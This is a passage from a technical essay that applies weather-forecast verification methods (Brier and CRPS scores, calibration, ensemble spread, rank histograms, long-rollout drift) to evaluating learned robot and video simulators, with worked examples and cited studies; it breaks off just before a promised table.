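The developer can easily repair part of that poor result by treating every prediction of 0.8 as 0.6, which lowers the score to 0.20 and doubles the skill to about 17 per cent. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* generalises this by defining reliability as the improvement from recalibration, and resolution as the recalibrated forecast's remaining advantage over the base rate. Relabelling the predictions cannot add resolution. A simulator that always predicted 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated here but would have no resolution, so it could not help the developer choose which attempts to make.

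Weather centres can see how much of the gap between two models recalibration removes. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared wind forecasts from two systems at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), one based on physics and one on machine learning, at 9,246 stations over five months of 2025. The raw physics-based forecasts were substantially better at every range. Recalibrating both systems against recent observations greatly reduced the gap, which was then significant mostly at short range. Recalibration assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which is a safer assumption for wind than for a robot simulator. The correction from 0.8 to 0.6 came from particular policies, and a newly trained policy may go wrong in other ways.

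Small samples distort the parts of the Brier score. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* points out that the standard calculation makes reliability look worse than it is. In the example, perfectly calibrated forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 would still show a reliability term of about 0.003 by chance, so most of the measured 0.02 reflects real miscalibration. With five cases in each group, chance alone would produce about 0.03.

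A simulator's score also depends on how many rollouts the developer runs per case. If a perfect simulator is run once per case on a task with an even chance of success, every forecast is 0 or 1 and half of them are wrong. The expected Brier score is then 0.5, twice the score from always forecasting 0.5 (lower is better). With ten rollouts per case, it falls to 0.275. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) describes a "fair" version of a related score that removes the penalty for having few rollouts. Without such a correction, the difference in score between a simulator run once per case and another run fifty times partly reflects how much computing each one used.

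The choice of baseline can also make a simulator appear skilful when it isn't. Suppose half the test cases involve rigid cups, which a policy puts away 90 per cent of the time, and half involve floppy bags, which it puts away 10 per cent of the time. A simulator that outputs 0.9 for every cup and 0.1 for every bag has a skill of 64 per cent against the overall success rate, though it cannot tell a good grasp of a cup from a bad one. Its skill is zero against a separate base rate for each type of object. Averages can hide weaknesses too. In *SAFE*, Masi and Balestriero (2025) broke down the errors of AI weather models by country, region, income and whether the location was on land or at sea, and every model they tested did markedly better in some places than in others.

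### Forecasts of a quantity, and why scores should be proper

Many useful predictions are quantities, such as how far a cup rolls. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to them. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the quantity is at most $z$, and let $y$ be the value observed. The CRPS adds up the squared error of that probability over every possible threshold:

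$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

Here $\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}$ equals 1 if $y\le z$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form is convenient for a simulator because the simulator's rollouts are draws from its forecast. The score has the same units as the predicted quantity, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value.

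Suppose the gripper knocks over a cup, which is equally likely to roll 10 centimetres left or right. If half the rollouts go left and half go right, their average distance from the real cup is 10 centimetres. Subtracting half the average distance between two rollouts, which is 5 centimetres, gives a CRPS of 5 centimetres. A forecast that the cup stays in the middle scores 10 centimetres, and a forecast that it always rolls left scores 10 centimetres on average.

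Both scores are proper, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. Some plausible alternatives, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, are not proper. Suppose a grasp works 60 per cent of the time. Under the absolute difference, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.48, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.40. A developer who used that score to choose between simulators would favour overconfident ones. Under the Brier score, where lower is also better, the forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24 and the forecast of 1 has 0.40.

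Proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which scores robot policies' confidence in their own success, notes that the Brier penalty for one case never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty grows without limit. An unlimited penalty suits safety work, where assigning zero probability to an accident that then happens ought to be disqualifying. However, a simulator run ten times will often give a rare accident a frequency of zero, so anyone using the logarithmic score must first decide how to turn small counts into probabilities. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score, like the Brier score, can be split into terms that include reliability and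 resolution.

### The double penalty

Suppose a cup covers 1,000 pixels, and a simulator draws it perfectly but slightly too far to the left, so that the real and simulated cups don't overlap. The video is wrong in 2,000 pixels, 1,000 where the cup should be and 1,000 where the simulator drew it. A simulator that leaves the cup out entirely is wrong in only 1,000. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts once as a miss and once as a false alarm.

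Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short derivation of its effect. Scale the weather so that its standard deviation is 1, and let a forecast have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with what happens. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2+1-2\rho\sigma$$

which is smallest when $\sigma=\rho$. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast with realistic variation ($\sigma=1$) has an error of 1, the same as a flat forecast of the average. Halving the variation cuts the error to 0.75, though the forecast contains no new information about the weather. A model trained on squared error therefore learns to fade out whatever it cannot place exactly.

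Simulators trained to minimise squared error lose fine detail first. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates, using an approximation for small shifts, that a 50-kilometre displacement produces 1,600 times as much squared error for a thunderstorm system as for a planet-sized wave. Subich and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's GraphCast model made the 2022 storm Eunice too weak and too smooth when forecasting it three and a half days ahead. They briefly retrained the model with a loss that separately penalises errors in the amount of variation at each scale and errors in where that variation occurs. The finest scale at which its weather had realistic strength went from 1,250 kilometres to 160, and its predictions of tropical cyclone strength improved.

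Squared error rewards weather models and models that predict the next video frame for averaging over possible outcomes. Video models that generate a sharp sample instead of an average can avoid this incentive in training, but it returns if the developer then uses squared pixel error to choose between versions.

One remedy is to use spatial scores, such as neighbourhood methods, which accept a forecast that is right within some distance. Loveday and Hertneky treat every forecast value in a rectangle around a rain gauge as an equally likely forecast for the gauge, and score the collection with the CRPS. They compared 32 months of rain forecasts from GraphCast, whose grid points are roughly 25 kilometres apart, and HRRR, an American physics-based model with a 3-kilometre grid. For heavy rain, GraphCast was better at all forecast times when they used only the grid point nearest the gauge from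 each model. When they used all the values from a similar area for both models, HRRR was better at short range but not further ahead. GraphCast is the smoother model, and its apparent advantage at short range depended on how strictly the score treated position.

For a robot, the size of the neighbourhood should depend on the task. A two-centimetre error may not matter for a cup falling into a wide box, but it turns a good grasp into a miss. Object-based scores avoid the need for a single tolerance by matching each forecast storm to an observed one and reporting errors in location, size and shape separately. A developer could do the same with cups, since a tracker can follow them in both real and generated video.

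### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if forecasters are judged only on the disasters that happened, their best strategy is to predict disaster constantly. People naturally judge this way after a disaster, when they ask who predicted it. The paper recalls the Italian seismologists whom a court convicted in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, and whom the supreme court later acquitted.

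Their demonstration uses 10,000 random values, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable one. An ideal forecaster knows the predictable part and is honest about the rest. A climatological one knows only the long-run distribution. An "extremist" has the ideal forecaster's knowledge but deliberately adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only the highest 5 per cent of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
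|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Scoring only cases chosen by their outcome gives the best score to the forecaster that exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes, even though the CRPS is proper when applied to all cases. The effect fades when outcomes are highly predictable, but accidents usually aren't.

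Suppose a robotics team collects the starting scenes of twenty real runs in which an arm broke a glass, and counts how many breakages its simulator reproduces. A simulator in which every glass breaks would get a perfect score, so the team also has to include runs in which no glass broke. It may group runs by the simulator's prediction, since Lerch and colleagues show that selecting cases this way does no harm. Among all the runs given a 10 per cent chance of breakage, about a tenth should end in broken glass.

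The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps all the cases but counts only the thresholds that matter. It multiplies the integrand by a weight $w(z)$, chosen beforehand, such as 1 above the force that cracks a glass and 0 below it. A false alarm still worsens the score when the actual force is low, because the forecast gave too much probability to forces above the cracking point. For single-valued forecasts, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) gives weighted scores that work the same way.

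Weighting cannot make up for a shortage of accidents. In the table's last column, the scores of the ideal forecaster and one who knows only the climate barely differ. In one set of simulated comparisons, Lerch and colleagues found weighted scores no better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was right. Weighted scores address the intended question, but answering it confidently still requires many cases. Record-breaking events, which a later section covers, are even rarer.

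### Realism and falsification

The scores so far compare a forecast with an observation. Some machine-learning weather forecasts score well but still contain impossible values, such as negative rainfall. In response, *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026), a paper from ECMWF, separates three types of realism. Functional realism is closeness to what happened on each occasion, which verification measures. Structural realism is having the same statistics as the real weather over many occasions, such as the same average and amount of variation, which centres check with diagnostics. Physical realism is compatibility with scientific knowledge.

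A study of the storm Ciarán found that machine-learning models captured the storm's track well but generally underestimated its strongest winds. The models also sometimes poorly represented the processes that strengthened the storm.

The first two types can conflict. The formula of Subich and colleagues implies that when a model issues a single forecast, correcting its variation can increase its squared error. Probability forecasts under a proper score avoid this conflict, because better reliability always improves the score.

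Ben-Bouallègue proposes testing physical realism by falsification, which here means using established physics to reject forecasts. The term comes from Karl Popper, who used observations to reject theories. Researchers have, for example, nudged the simulated atmosphere in one place and checked whether the disturbance spreads as it should. Ben-Bouallègue acknowledges that a numerical measure of physical realism does not yet exist and may not be attainable, and that physical realism is sometimes more desired than needed. The paper's best argument for falsification is that scores usually miss hallucinations, features that are statistically plausible but plainly wrong to someone who understands the weather. Experts find them by looking at individual forecasts.

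Another advantage of falsification for robot simulators is that it needs no recording. Whatever the arm does, a cup should not pass through the table, and two cups should not become three. A developer can therefore check rollouts of a new policy that no real robot has run. But a rollout can pass this check and still be wrong, because physics permits many outcomes. If the arm grips a cup weakly, it may look physically possible both for the cup to slip and for it to stay in the grip, and only a real trial shows which happens.

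### Actions nobody took

A simulator must also predict the results of actions that nobody took, and these predictions, unlike weather forecasts, have no outcome to be scored against. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq et al., 2023) examines how far logged data can check such predictions for digital twins, which are simulators of how a particular real process responds to interventions. It restates a basic theorem of causal inference: if people sometimes did something other than a given sequence of actions, then without further assumptions even an infinite log does not determine what that sequence would have led to.

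A log can mislead a simulator when it leaves out the reasons for people's actions. Suppose operators squeeze hard only when a cup feels heavy, and the log doesn't record weight. Heavy cups also fall more often, so hard squeezes and drops are correlated in the log. A simulator that reproduces the log perfectly will predict that squeezing harder makes a cup more likely to fall, and it will still do well on every score described above.

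Evaluators can still use logs to refute a simulator. Suppose operators squeezed hard in 70 per cent of runs and succeeded in 90 per cent of those, or 63 per cent of all runs. If they had also squeezed hard in the other 30 per cent, those runs might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the overall success rate would lie between 63 and 93 per cent. A simulator that predicts 97 per cent is therefore wrong, whatever the operators' reasons for squeezing hard or not. A prediction within the bounds, such as 70 per cent, is consistent with the logs but could still be wrong. Cornish and colleagues build a statistical test on bounds of this kind and use intensive-care records to apply it to a simulator of human physiology.

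The bounds widen quickly as runs get longer. If the logged action has an independent 90 per cent chance of matching the action being evaluated at each of 20 steps, the whole sequence matches in only 12 per cent of runs, and the bounds are 88 percentage points apart. Cornish and colleagues narrow them by looking at subgroups in which the sequence was common, which helps where operators behaved predictably.

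Robots have an advantage over hospitals because their logs can avoid the problem of hidden reasons. The problem disappears if each action depends only on recorded information and independent chance. A log from a robot policy can meet that condition if it stores everything the policy received, but a log of human operators usually can't. Even so, a team that wants evidence about actions the policy never tried has to try them on a real robot, ideally choosing some actions at random.

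### Which quantities to score

The meteorologists' scores also work for learned simulators if the developer applies them to quantities that have a real counterpart and matter to the task.

| Quantity | Suitable scores | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Brier or logarithmic score, with skill over each task's base rate | Several rollouts per case; wrong physics can give the right result |
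| Object position | CRPS in centimetres, or object-based errors | Needs tracking, and a tolerance that suits the task |
| Contact | Brier score for whether the gripper touches the cup, CRPS for when | Cameras often cannot see the contact |
| Peak force or speed | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Video doesn't show force |
| Pixels | Squared error, over very short times only | The double penalty |

Latent models need an extra step, in which the model's internal numbers are turned into a prediction that a developer can score, such as a reward or position. The internal numbers have no observed counterpart, and distances between them aren't comparable across models, because a model could halve every distance by using different units. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) extends the Brier score to predictions of success made throughout a run. The extended score would also suit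 a latent model that outputs a chance of success at every step.

Comparing predicted and actual success rates for whole policies is popular because it is simple, but it can hide errors that cancel. In *DreamTrue* (2026), video models replayed 240 action sequences from four policies, and a conventional simulator supplied the true outcomes. An ordinary video model tended to show success after failed grasps. DreamTrue, a version trained to follow the actions more faithfully, cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Its overall bias was only 0.4 points, so its predicted rates were too high for some combinations of task and policy and too low for others. Scoring each attempt separately would show whether it also predicted which attempts succeeded.

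Probabilities from repeated rollouts deserve a check of their own. Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *CaliBench*, asked six video models to generate events with known odds, such as a die roll or a ball falling through rows of pegs, and made 32 videos of each. Most combinations of model and scene departed significantly from the true odds, usually by producing a few outcomes far too often. Google's Veo 3.1 gave the same result on every scorable die roll. Each of those videos might look right by itself, so a judge who watches them one at a time would not notice. (How an ensemble of rollouts should spread is the next section's subject.)

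Sadeghi and colleagues also counted the videos that had no readable outcome. On the roulette wheel, several models often left the ball in an ambiguous place. A developer who drops such rollouts before computing a Brier score may be dropping the hardest cases, so the share of unreadable rollouts should be reported with the score.

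## Ensemble spread as a test of a simulator's confidence

Running a simulator several times from the same start produces different rollouts, and the size of the differences implies a margin of error. If ten simulated cups all stop within a centimetre of one another, a developer will expect the real cup to stop there too. Meteorologists call such a set of forecasts an ensemble. They have several ways of checking whether an ensemble's spread matches its errors, and most of them also apply to learned simulators.

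### Why weather centres run ensembles

Nobody can measure the atmosphere's current state exactly, and small differences in that state grow until they change the weather. A single forecast doesn't show how much its result depends on gaps and errors in the measurements. Since 1992, ECMWF and its American counterpart have therefore run their models many times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the observations. The models also simplify clouds and other processes smaller than their grid, which adds uncertainty. To represent this uncertainty, forecasting centres add random disturbances while the model runs, or combine several models.

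A robot simulator faces uncertainty about the starting state, such as a cup's unseen weight, and about the model, such as whether it correctly predicts how a cup of known weight moves when the gripper takes it by the rim. Many learned simulators represent only part of this uncertainty. *Xaurora* (Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, 2026) builds a weather ensemble entirely from random draws inside one model and by design leaves out uncertainty about the starting state. Repeated rollouts of a video model from one set of camera images also differ only through random draws inside the model, so they will include both heavy and light cups only if the model has learned to vary the weight at random.

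### The spread-skill ratio

The simplest check compares the spread of the members with the error of their average. Let $M$ be the number of members. Let $s$ be the spread, which is the square root of the members' variance averaged over many cases, and let $e$ be the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. The spread-skill ratio is

$$\text{ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\;\frac{s}{e}$$

The square root corrects for the limited number of members. Suppose the real outcome behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $M$ members varies around the distribution's mean with variance $\sigma^2/M$, so the expected squared distance between that average and the real outcome is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/M = \sigma^2(M+1)/M$. Even a perfect ensemble therefore has an error slightly larger than its spread. The correction is about 10 per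 cent for five members and 1 per cent for fifty.

Suppose a developer runs ten rollouts per case and records where the cup stops. The spread is 1.2 centimetres and the error of the mean is 2.0 centimetres, so the ratio is $\sqrt{1.1}\times 1.2/2.0$, or 0.63. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident, which meteorologists call underdispersed. If the errors follow a bell curve, an interval that should contain the real cup 90 per cent of the time will contain it only about 70 per cent of the time, a percentage known as the interval's coverage.

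Bias can also produce a ratio of 0.63, so widening the spread by a factor of about 1.6 may be the wrong repair. For example, the ratio is the same if the simulator places every cup about 1.6 centimetres too far left and is otherwise perfect. Subtracting the bias would then fix the forecasts, and widening the spread would only hide it. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) points out that weather centres often tune their ensembles on spread and error alone, and that this can make the forecasts worse.

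The ratio is most useful for quantities such as position or force. When the outcome is only success or failure, the predicted probability determines the spread, so the ratio gives little information beyond the reliability term of the Brier score.

### Rank histograms

A rank histogram counts how often the real outcome falls in each position among the sorted ensemble members. For example, ten simulated resting places for a cup, sorted from left to right, divide the table into eleven slots, and the real cup lands in one of them. If the real resting place comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, every slot is equally likely, and over many cases the bars will be about equal in height.

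| Shape | Where the real cup tends to land | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Equally often in every slot | The spread is about right |
| U-shaped | Beyond all or nearly all the members | Too little spread |
| Humped | In the middle slots | Too much spread |
| Sloped | Towards one end | Bias |

Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that each of the two most common readings of a rank histogram can be wrong. A U shape can come from biases that differ between situations, which more spread would not fix. A flat histogram can come from faults that cancel. In one of Hamill's examples, some forecasts are too low, some are too high, and some spread too widely. The first two groups produce opposite slopes that add up to a U, and the third produces a hump that fills in its middle. A simulator could pass the test in the same way if it put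 rigid cups too far left and floppy bags too far right, and spread its predictions for bottles too widely.

Histograms of single quantities also miss errors in how the quantities vary together. The positions of the gripper and the cup might each have a flat histogram even though many rollouts show the cup hanging in the air beside the gripper. A histogram of the distance between them would expose the fault. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), which describes a weather model from Nvidia, gives an extreme example. Shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble separately at every point on the map would produce impossible weather without worsening the CRPS.

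Measurement error, such as a tracker misplacing the real cup by a centimetre, makes the cup seem to fall outside the ensemble more often than it does. Dirkson and Buehner therefore subtract the variance of the measurement error from the squared forecast error. Hamill notes that a statistical test of flatness also needs independent cases. The 100 frames in a ten-second video at ten frames a second count as little more than one independent case.

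Even a single consistent fault can leave both the ratio and the histogram looking correct. In one of their idealised experiments, Dirkson and Buehner generated 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each. Each member varied less from case to case than reality did, with a variance of 0.6 instead of 1, yet the spread matched the error and the histogram was flat. If the quantity were the peak force on a glass, measured in units of its real standard deviation, the experiment's settings would imply a spread of about 0.32 in every case. When the ensemble mean was close to the average force, the real force would typically lie within 0.15 of it, so the spread would be too wide. When the ensemble mean was 1.5 above average, the real force would be about 2.1 above average, exceeding the ensemble mean by nearly twice the spread.

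This ensemble is overconfident about the forces most likely to break the glass and harmlessly underconfident elsewhere. Dirkson and Buehner found the fault by comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies, and the ensemble substantially under-forecast extreme events. They propose three separate checks: whether the members have the right average, whether they have the right variance over many cases, and whether they correlate with one another as strongly as with the truth. The correlation check is the most informative about shared errors, because members that resemble one another more than they resemble reality make the simulator look more certain than it should.

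### Spread that varies from case to case

A single ratio also can't show whether the spread is larger for hard cases than for easy ones. Suppose the typical error is 1 centimetre for rigid cups and 2.6 for floppy bags, with equally many of each. A large ensemble with a spread of 2 centimetres for both has a ratio of about 1, but its spread doesn't show that its predictions are less accurate for bags.

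A binned spread-skill comparison tests for this. The evaluator sorts the cases by spread, divides them into groups, and compares the spread with the error within each group. In a good ensemble, the groups with larger spread have proportionally larger errors. In the example above, all the cases have the same spread, so the spread carries no information about difficulty. The ensemble in Dirkson and Buehner's experiment has the same limitation. Grouping its cases by predicted force instead of by spread would reveal the problem.

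Each group needs many cases because spread predicts the typical size of an error, not the size of any particular one. If errors follow a bell-shaped distribution with a spread of 2 centimetres, about one in ten will be smaller than a quarter of a centimetre by chance. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) notes that errors vary considerably at a given spread even when forecasts are perfectly reliable. For the same reason, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) argue in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and skill. They expect spread to be most useful when it is unusually large or small. A developer who finds a weak correlation in a robot simulator should therefore compare it with the correlation that a perfect ensemble with the same range of spreads would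 achieve, rather than with 1.

Correcting the ratio can destroy this information. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) examined temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra river. Statistical correction could make the spread match the error as well as it would in a perfect ensemble, but it could also lose the potential information in how the spread varied from case to case. That variation may be more valuable to a robot developer than the match, because it can indicate which rollouts to repeat on a real arm.

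### Recent results

The best learned weather models now have ratios close to 1. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) built on a system that turns raw observations directly into forecasts. They drew seven starting states by adding random noise to the part that estimates the present atmosphere. From each state they ran seven forecasts, randomly switching off small parts of the forecasting network (dropout), for a total of 49 members. Over 337 start dates in 2018, the average ratio was 0.60 at the start, 1.03 after one day, 0.95 after five days and 0.93 after ten.

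The improvement on the first day came mostly from the forecasting network, whose random variation supplied 87 per cent of the variance by then. Part of that variation made up for starting states that were too similar. When the team trained the network on starting states without noise, the network produced less spread, and the starting states' share of the first-day variance rose from 14 to 25 per cent. A total ratio near 1 therefore doesn't show that each source of uncertainty is the right size. If one source changes, for instance because a new camera shows the cup's position more precisely, the sources may no longer offset each other.

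The result also depends on what the forecasts are compared with. The ratios above use ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also supplied the training targets. Against weather station measurements, a version of the system trained for station forecasts had ratios of 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature and 0.80 to 0.97 for wind.

An ensemble can also be well calibrated but inaccurate, because large errors still give a ratio of 1 if the spread is equally large. After one day, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had a worse ratio than Almeida and colleagues' system, at 1.24, which means that it spread too widely. Yet the CRPS of Almeida and colleagues' system, for which lower is better, was 71 per cent higher on average than ECMWF's.

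Bonev and colleagues tested FourCastNet 3 with 50 members over the whole of 2020 and report spread-skill ratios approaching 1. Its rank histograms show slightly too much spread for the first 24 hours, then too little, and then gradually flatten. They trained the model with 16 members, so its calibration carried over to a larger ensemble. However, the test covered the same planet as the training data and took its starting states from the same archive, while the policies tested in a robot simulator change more than that.

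Results for video models are worse. In *EO-WM*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a world model that predicts satellite images of vegetation from earlier images and the weather. The weather plays the role that an agent's actions play in a robot simulator. For comparison, they adapted Wan2.1, a general-purpose video generator, to the same task. They drew five forecasts per case from each model and checked the predicted greenness of the vegetation.

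| Model | Spread-skill ratio | Coverage of the nominal 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, adapted | 0.58 | 38% |
| EO-WM | 0.64 | 52% |

Both models are overconfident, though less so than these numbers suggest. Luo and colleagues define the ratio without correcting for ensemble size. With five members, the correction would raise the values to about 0.63 and 0.71. Five samples are also too few to produce a true 90 per cent interval. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, the real value would fall outside the range of five samples one time in three, so the best possible coverage is about 67 per cent. Coverage of 52 per cent is moderately below that, and 38 per cent is far below it. A developer who relied on the nominal 90 per cent would find real values outside either model's interval far more often than expected.

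### Random draws and disagreement between models

The spread of an ensemble can reflect two kinds of uncertainty, known as aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that the model cannot reduce, such as which way a knocked cup will roll. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, which comes from limited data and imperfect training. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses these terms, and its forecasting system, FGN, represents both kinds. FGN combines four models trained from different random initial parameters, and each model also produces varied forecasts through random draws. The ensemble contains equal numbers of forecasts from each model, and each forecast uses a single model from beginning to end.

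Suppose four simulators each run the same grasp many times. In one situation, the cup stays in the gripper in half of each simulator's rollouts. In another, it always stays in two of the simulators and always falls in the other two. The pooled forecast is 50 per cent in both situations, with a total variance of 0.25. The simulators all predict a toss-up in the first situation but disagree about the physics in the second. More real data would probably resolve the disagreement but would not make a toss-up more predictable.

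The law of total variance separates the two:

$$\text{total variance}=\text{average variance within models}+\text{variance between model means}$$

With few rollouts, chance makes simulators appear to disagree. If four identical simulators each run a grasp that succeeds half the time, and each runs it ten times, their success rates will typically differ from one half by about 0.16. To correct for this, the variance within models is divided by the number of rollouts per model and subtracted from the variance between models. Almeida and colleagues use the same correction to separate the spread due to their starting states from the spread due to the forecasting network.

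They also tested that separation by withholding the observations from the most influential satellite instrument. The variance attributed to the starting states rose by 66 to 84 per cent over the first four days, while the variance attributed to the forecasting network changed by at most about 10 per cent, which supports the separation. But the total variance changed by no more than 4 per cent, because the starting states contributed so little of it, so anyone watching only the total would hardly have noticed the loss of data. A robotics team could run the same test by covering one of the four cameras and checking whether the relevant part of the spread grows.

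The spread among rollouts from a single video model mostly reflects the randomness that the model has learned, and that randomness can be wrong. In CaliBench, for example, Veo produced identical die rolls.

### Disagreement as a warning for agents

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted ensembles of models to find where a learned simulator was unreliable. PETS, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains several small neural networks on different resamplings of the same data. Each network predicts a probability distribution over the next state. To evaluate a plan, PETS simulates it many times, using different networks across runs, and averages the rewards. Where the networks' predictions differ, the runs diverge, so a plan that works under only one network gets a mediocre average.

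Two methods from 2020 turned uncertainty into an explicit warning. MOReL measures the largest distance between any two networks' predictions for a state and action. If the distance exceeds a threshold, MOReL treats the situation as unknown and ends the simulated run with a low reward. This resembles the way Kearns and Singh merged rarely visited states, with disagreement in place of a count. MOPO instead subtracts a penalty from the reward. In its main version, the penalty comes from the largest standard deviation that any network gives for its own prediction, so it relies on stated noise more than on disagreement. (A later section covers what such penalties achieve during training.)

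Disagreement can act as a warning because the data constrain the networks only in the situations they cover. Networks that fit recordings of thousands of grasps by the handle must predict those grasps similarly, but if the recordings include no grasps by the rim, different random initial parameters will often lead to different predictions about those.

Training several copies of a network takes little compute only if the network is small. The first stage of training FourCastNet 3 alone used 1,024 graphics processors for 78 hours. Developers of large models therefore look for substitutes, such as dropout, which Almeida and colleagues used to get many forecasts from one trained network. Almeida and colleagues say that separately trained networks would be a stronger reference for model uncertainty but would take more compute to train.

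In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei and colleagues (2025) train a single robot-video model to output a confidence for each small region of the frames it generates. They train it with proper scoring rules and display the confidence as a heat map over the video. This takes less compute than an ensemble, and it could show a developer that confidence is low around a cup but not around the wall. However, the confidence is itself a learned prediction, so it is best supported in scenes that resemble the training data, and a policy that does something new takes the model away from those data.

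### When every model is wrong

Models trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Suppose five simulators predict where a cup will stop. They share an error of 3 centimetres because none of them learned that the table slopes, and each also has an independent error of about 1 centimetre. Their spread is about 1 centimetre, but their average is off by about 3. Adding more models trained the same way reduces the independent part of the average's error, but the shared error stays at 3 centimetres and the spread stays at about 1.

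Some shared errors come from what the data omit. In the earlier example of operators who squeeze heavy cups harder, every model that fits the log well will learn that hard squeezes cause drops, whatever its initial parameters. Even unlimited data won't make the models' predictions differ, because the log supports the wrong conclusion. Other shared errors come from the design. If no model receives information about touch, or if all of them are adapted from one pretrained video generator, they may fail in the same way. FGN's four models differ in their random initial parameters, so their agreement is weak evidence against errors that come from their shared training data.

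Large disagreement between models is better evidence of error than small disagreement is of accuracy. If two models make incompatible predictions about the same grasp, at least one must be wrong, and the developer learns this without a real trial. Agreement shows only that the data and design led both models to the same answer. Combining models with different data and designs, as some weather centres do, makes agreement more informative, though the models may still share errors.

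Where real outcomes are available, comparing predictions with them can expose an error that all the ensemble's members share. In the sloping-table example, the spread-skill ratio would be about 0.36, far below 1. A developer could then triple the spread to match the error, but any recalibration is reliable only for the conditions it was fitted to, in this case that table and those cups.

Testing the grasps on which the models disagree most is an efficient use of real trials, because it resolves known doubts and provides useful training data. But a team that tests only those grasps will miss the errors that all its models share, so it also needs to run real trials on a random sample of the grasps on which the models agree.

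## Long runs: blurring, instability and drift

An ensemble's spread can match its errors over the first few seconds of a run but be badly wrong a minute later. Developers usually train a learned simulator on short steps that start from real recordings. In use, the simulator starts each step from its own last output, so an error in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) traces this loop in Ctrl-World, a simulator that generates robot video. Ctrl-World takes in six recent frames and the arm's planned positions, generates five new frames for each of three cameras, and adds them to the frames it will work from next. The input frames are always real in training, but a few steps into a long run they are all generated. If the first clip slightly blurs the rim of a bowl, the second is worse because the model never learned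 to continue from that kind of error, and the third has to continue from the second. In one of the paper's examples, a bowl dissolves into a blob within seconds. Training on more real recordings would not help, because they don't contain the model's own mistakes. One-step tests on real recordings miss the problem for the same reason, so they can understate $d$ in the coupling bound.

### Four faults

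Four different things go wrong in long runs, and a single error score confuses them. Take any quantity that varies, such as temperature or the position of a rolling cup, and measure it in units of its real standard deviation. Let $b$ be the simulator's average bias, $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation of its own values, and $\rho$ the correlation between simulated and real values. The expected squared error is

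$$b^2+\hat\sigma^2+1-2\rho\hat\sigma$$

which is the formula behind the double penalty with a term added for bias. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, so $\rho$ falls towards zero in a long run however good the simulator is. The error then depends on the other two terms:

| Fault | In a long run | Squared error when $\rho=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Growing random error | Simulated and real runs part, though each looks right | 2 |
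| Loss of fine detail | Variation shrinks, here to half its real size | 1.25 |
| Numerical blow-up | Values grow without limit | No limit |
| Wrong long-run average | The run settles, here one standard deviation off | 3 |

A perfect simulator scores 2, and the blurred simulator scores better. A simulator that halves the variation and has a bias of 0.87 also scores about 2, so the score can't distinguish it from a perfect one. Only measuring detail and the average separately would reveal its errors.

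Random error is a fault only if it grows at the wrong rate. Nobody can predict where a cup will be after it has bounced off three others, but a good simulator can still show how often such cups end up on the floor.

### Weather models left running

Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, ran eight AI weather models for two years, or 2,920 steps of six hours. They recorded the day on which extreme values began to grow exponentially, the day on which the weather stopped fitting the season, and the day on which energy at wavelengths below 400 kilometres passed a threshold based on the weather of 1990 to 2019. These are the results for air temperature near the ground:

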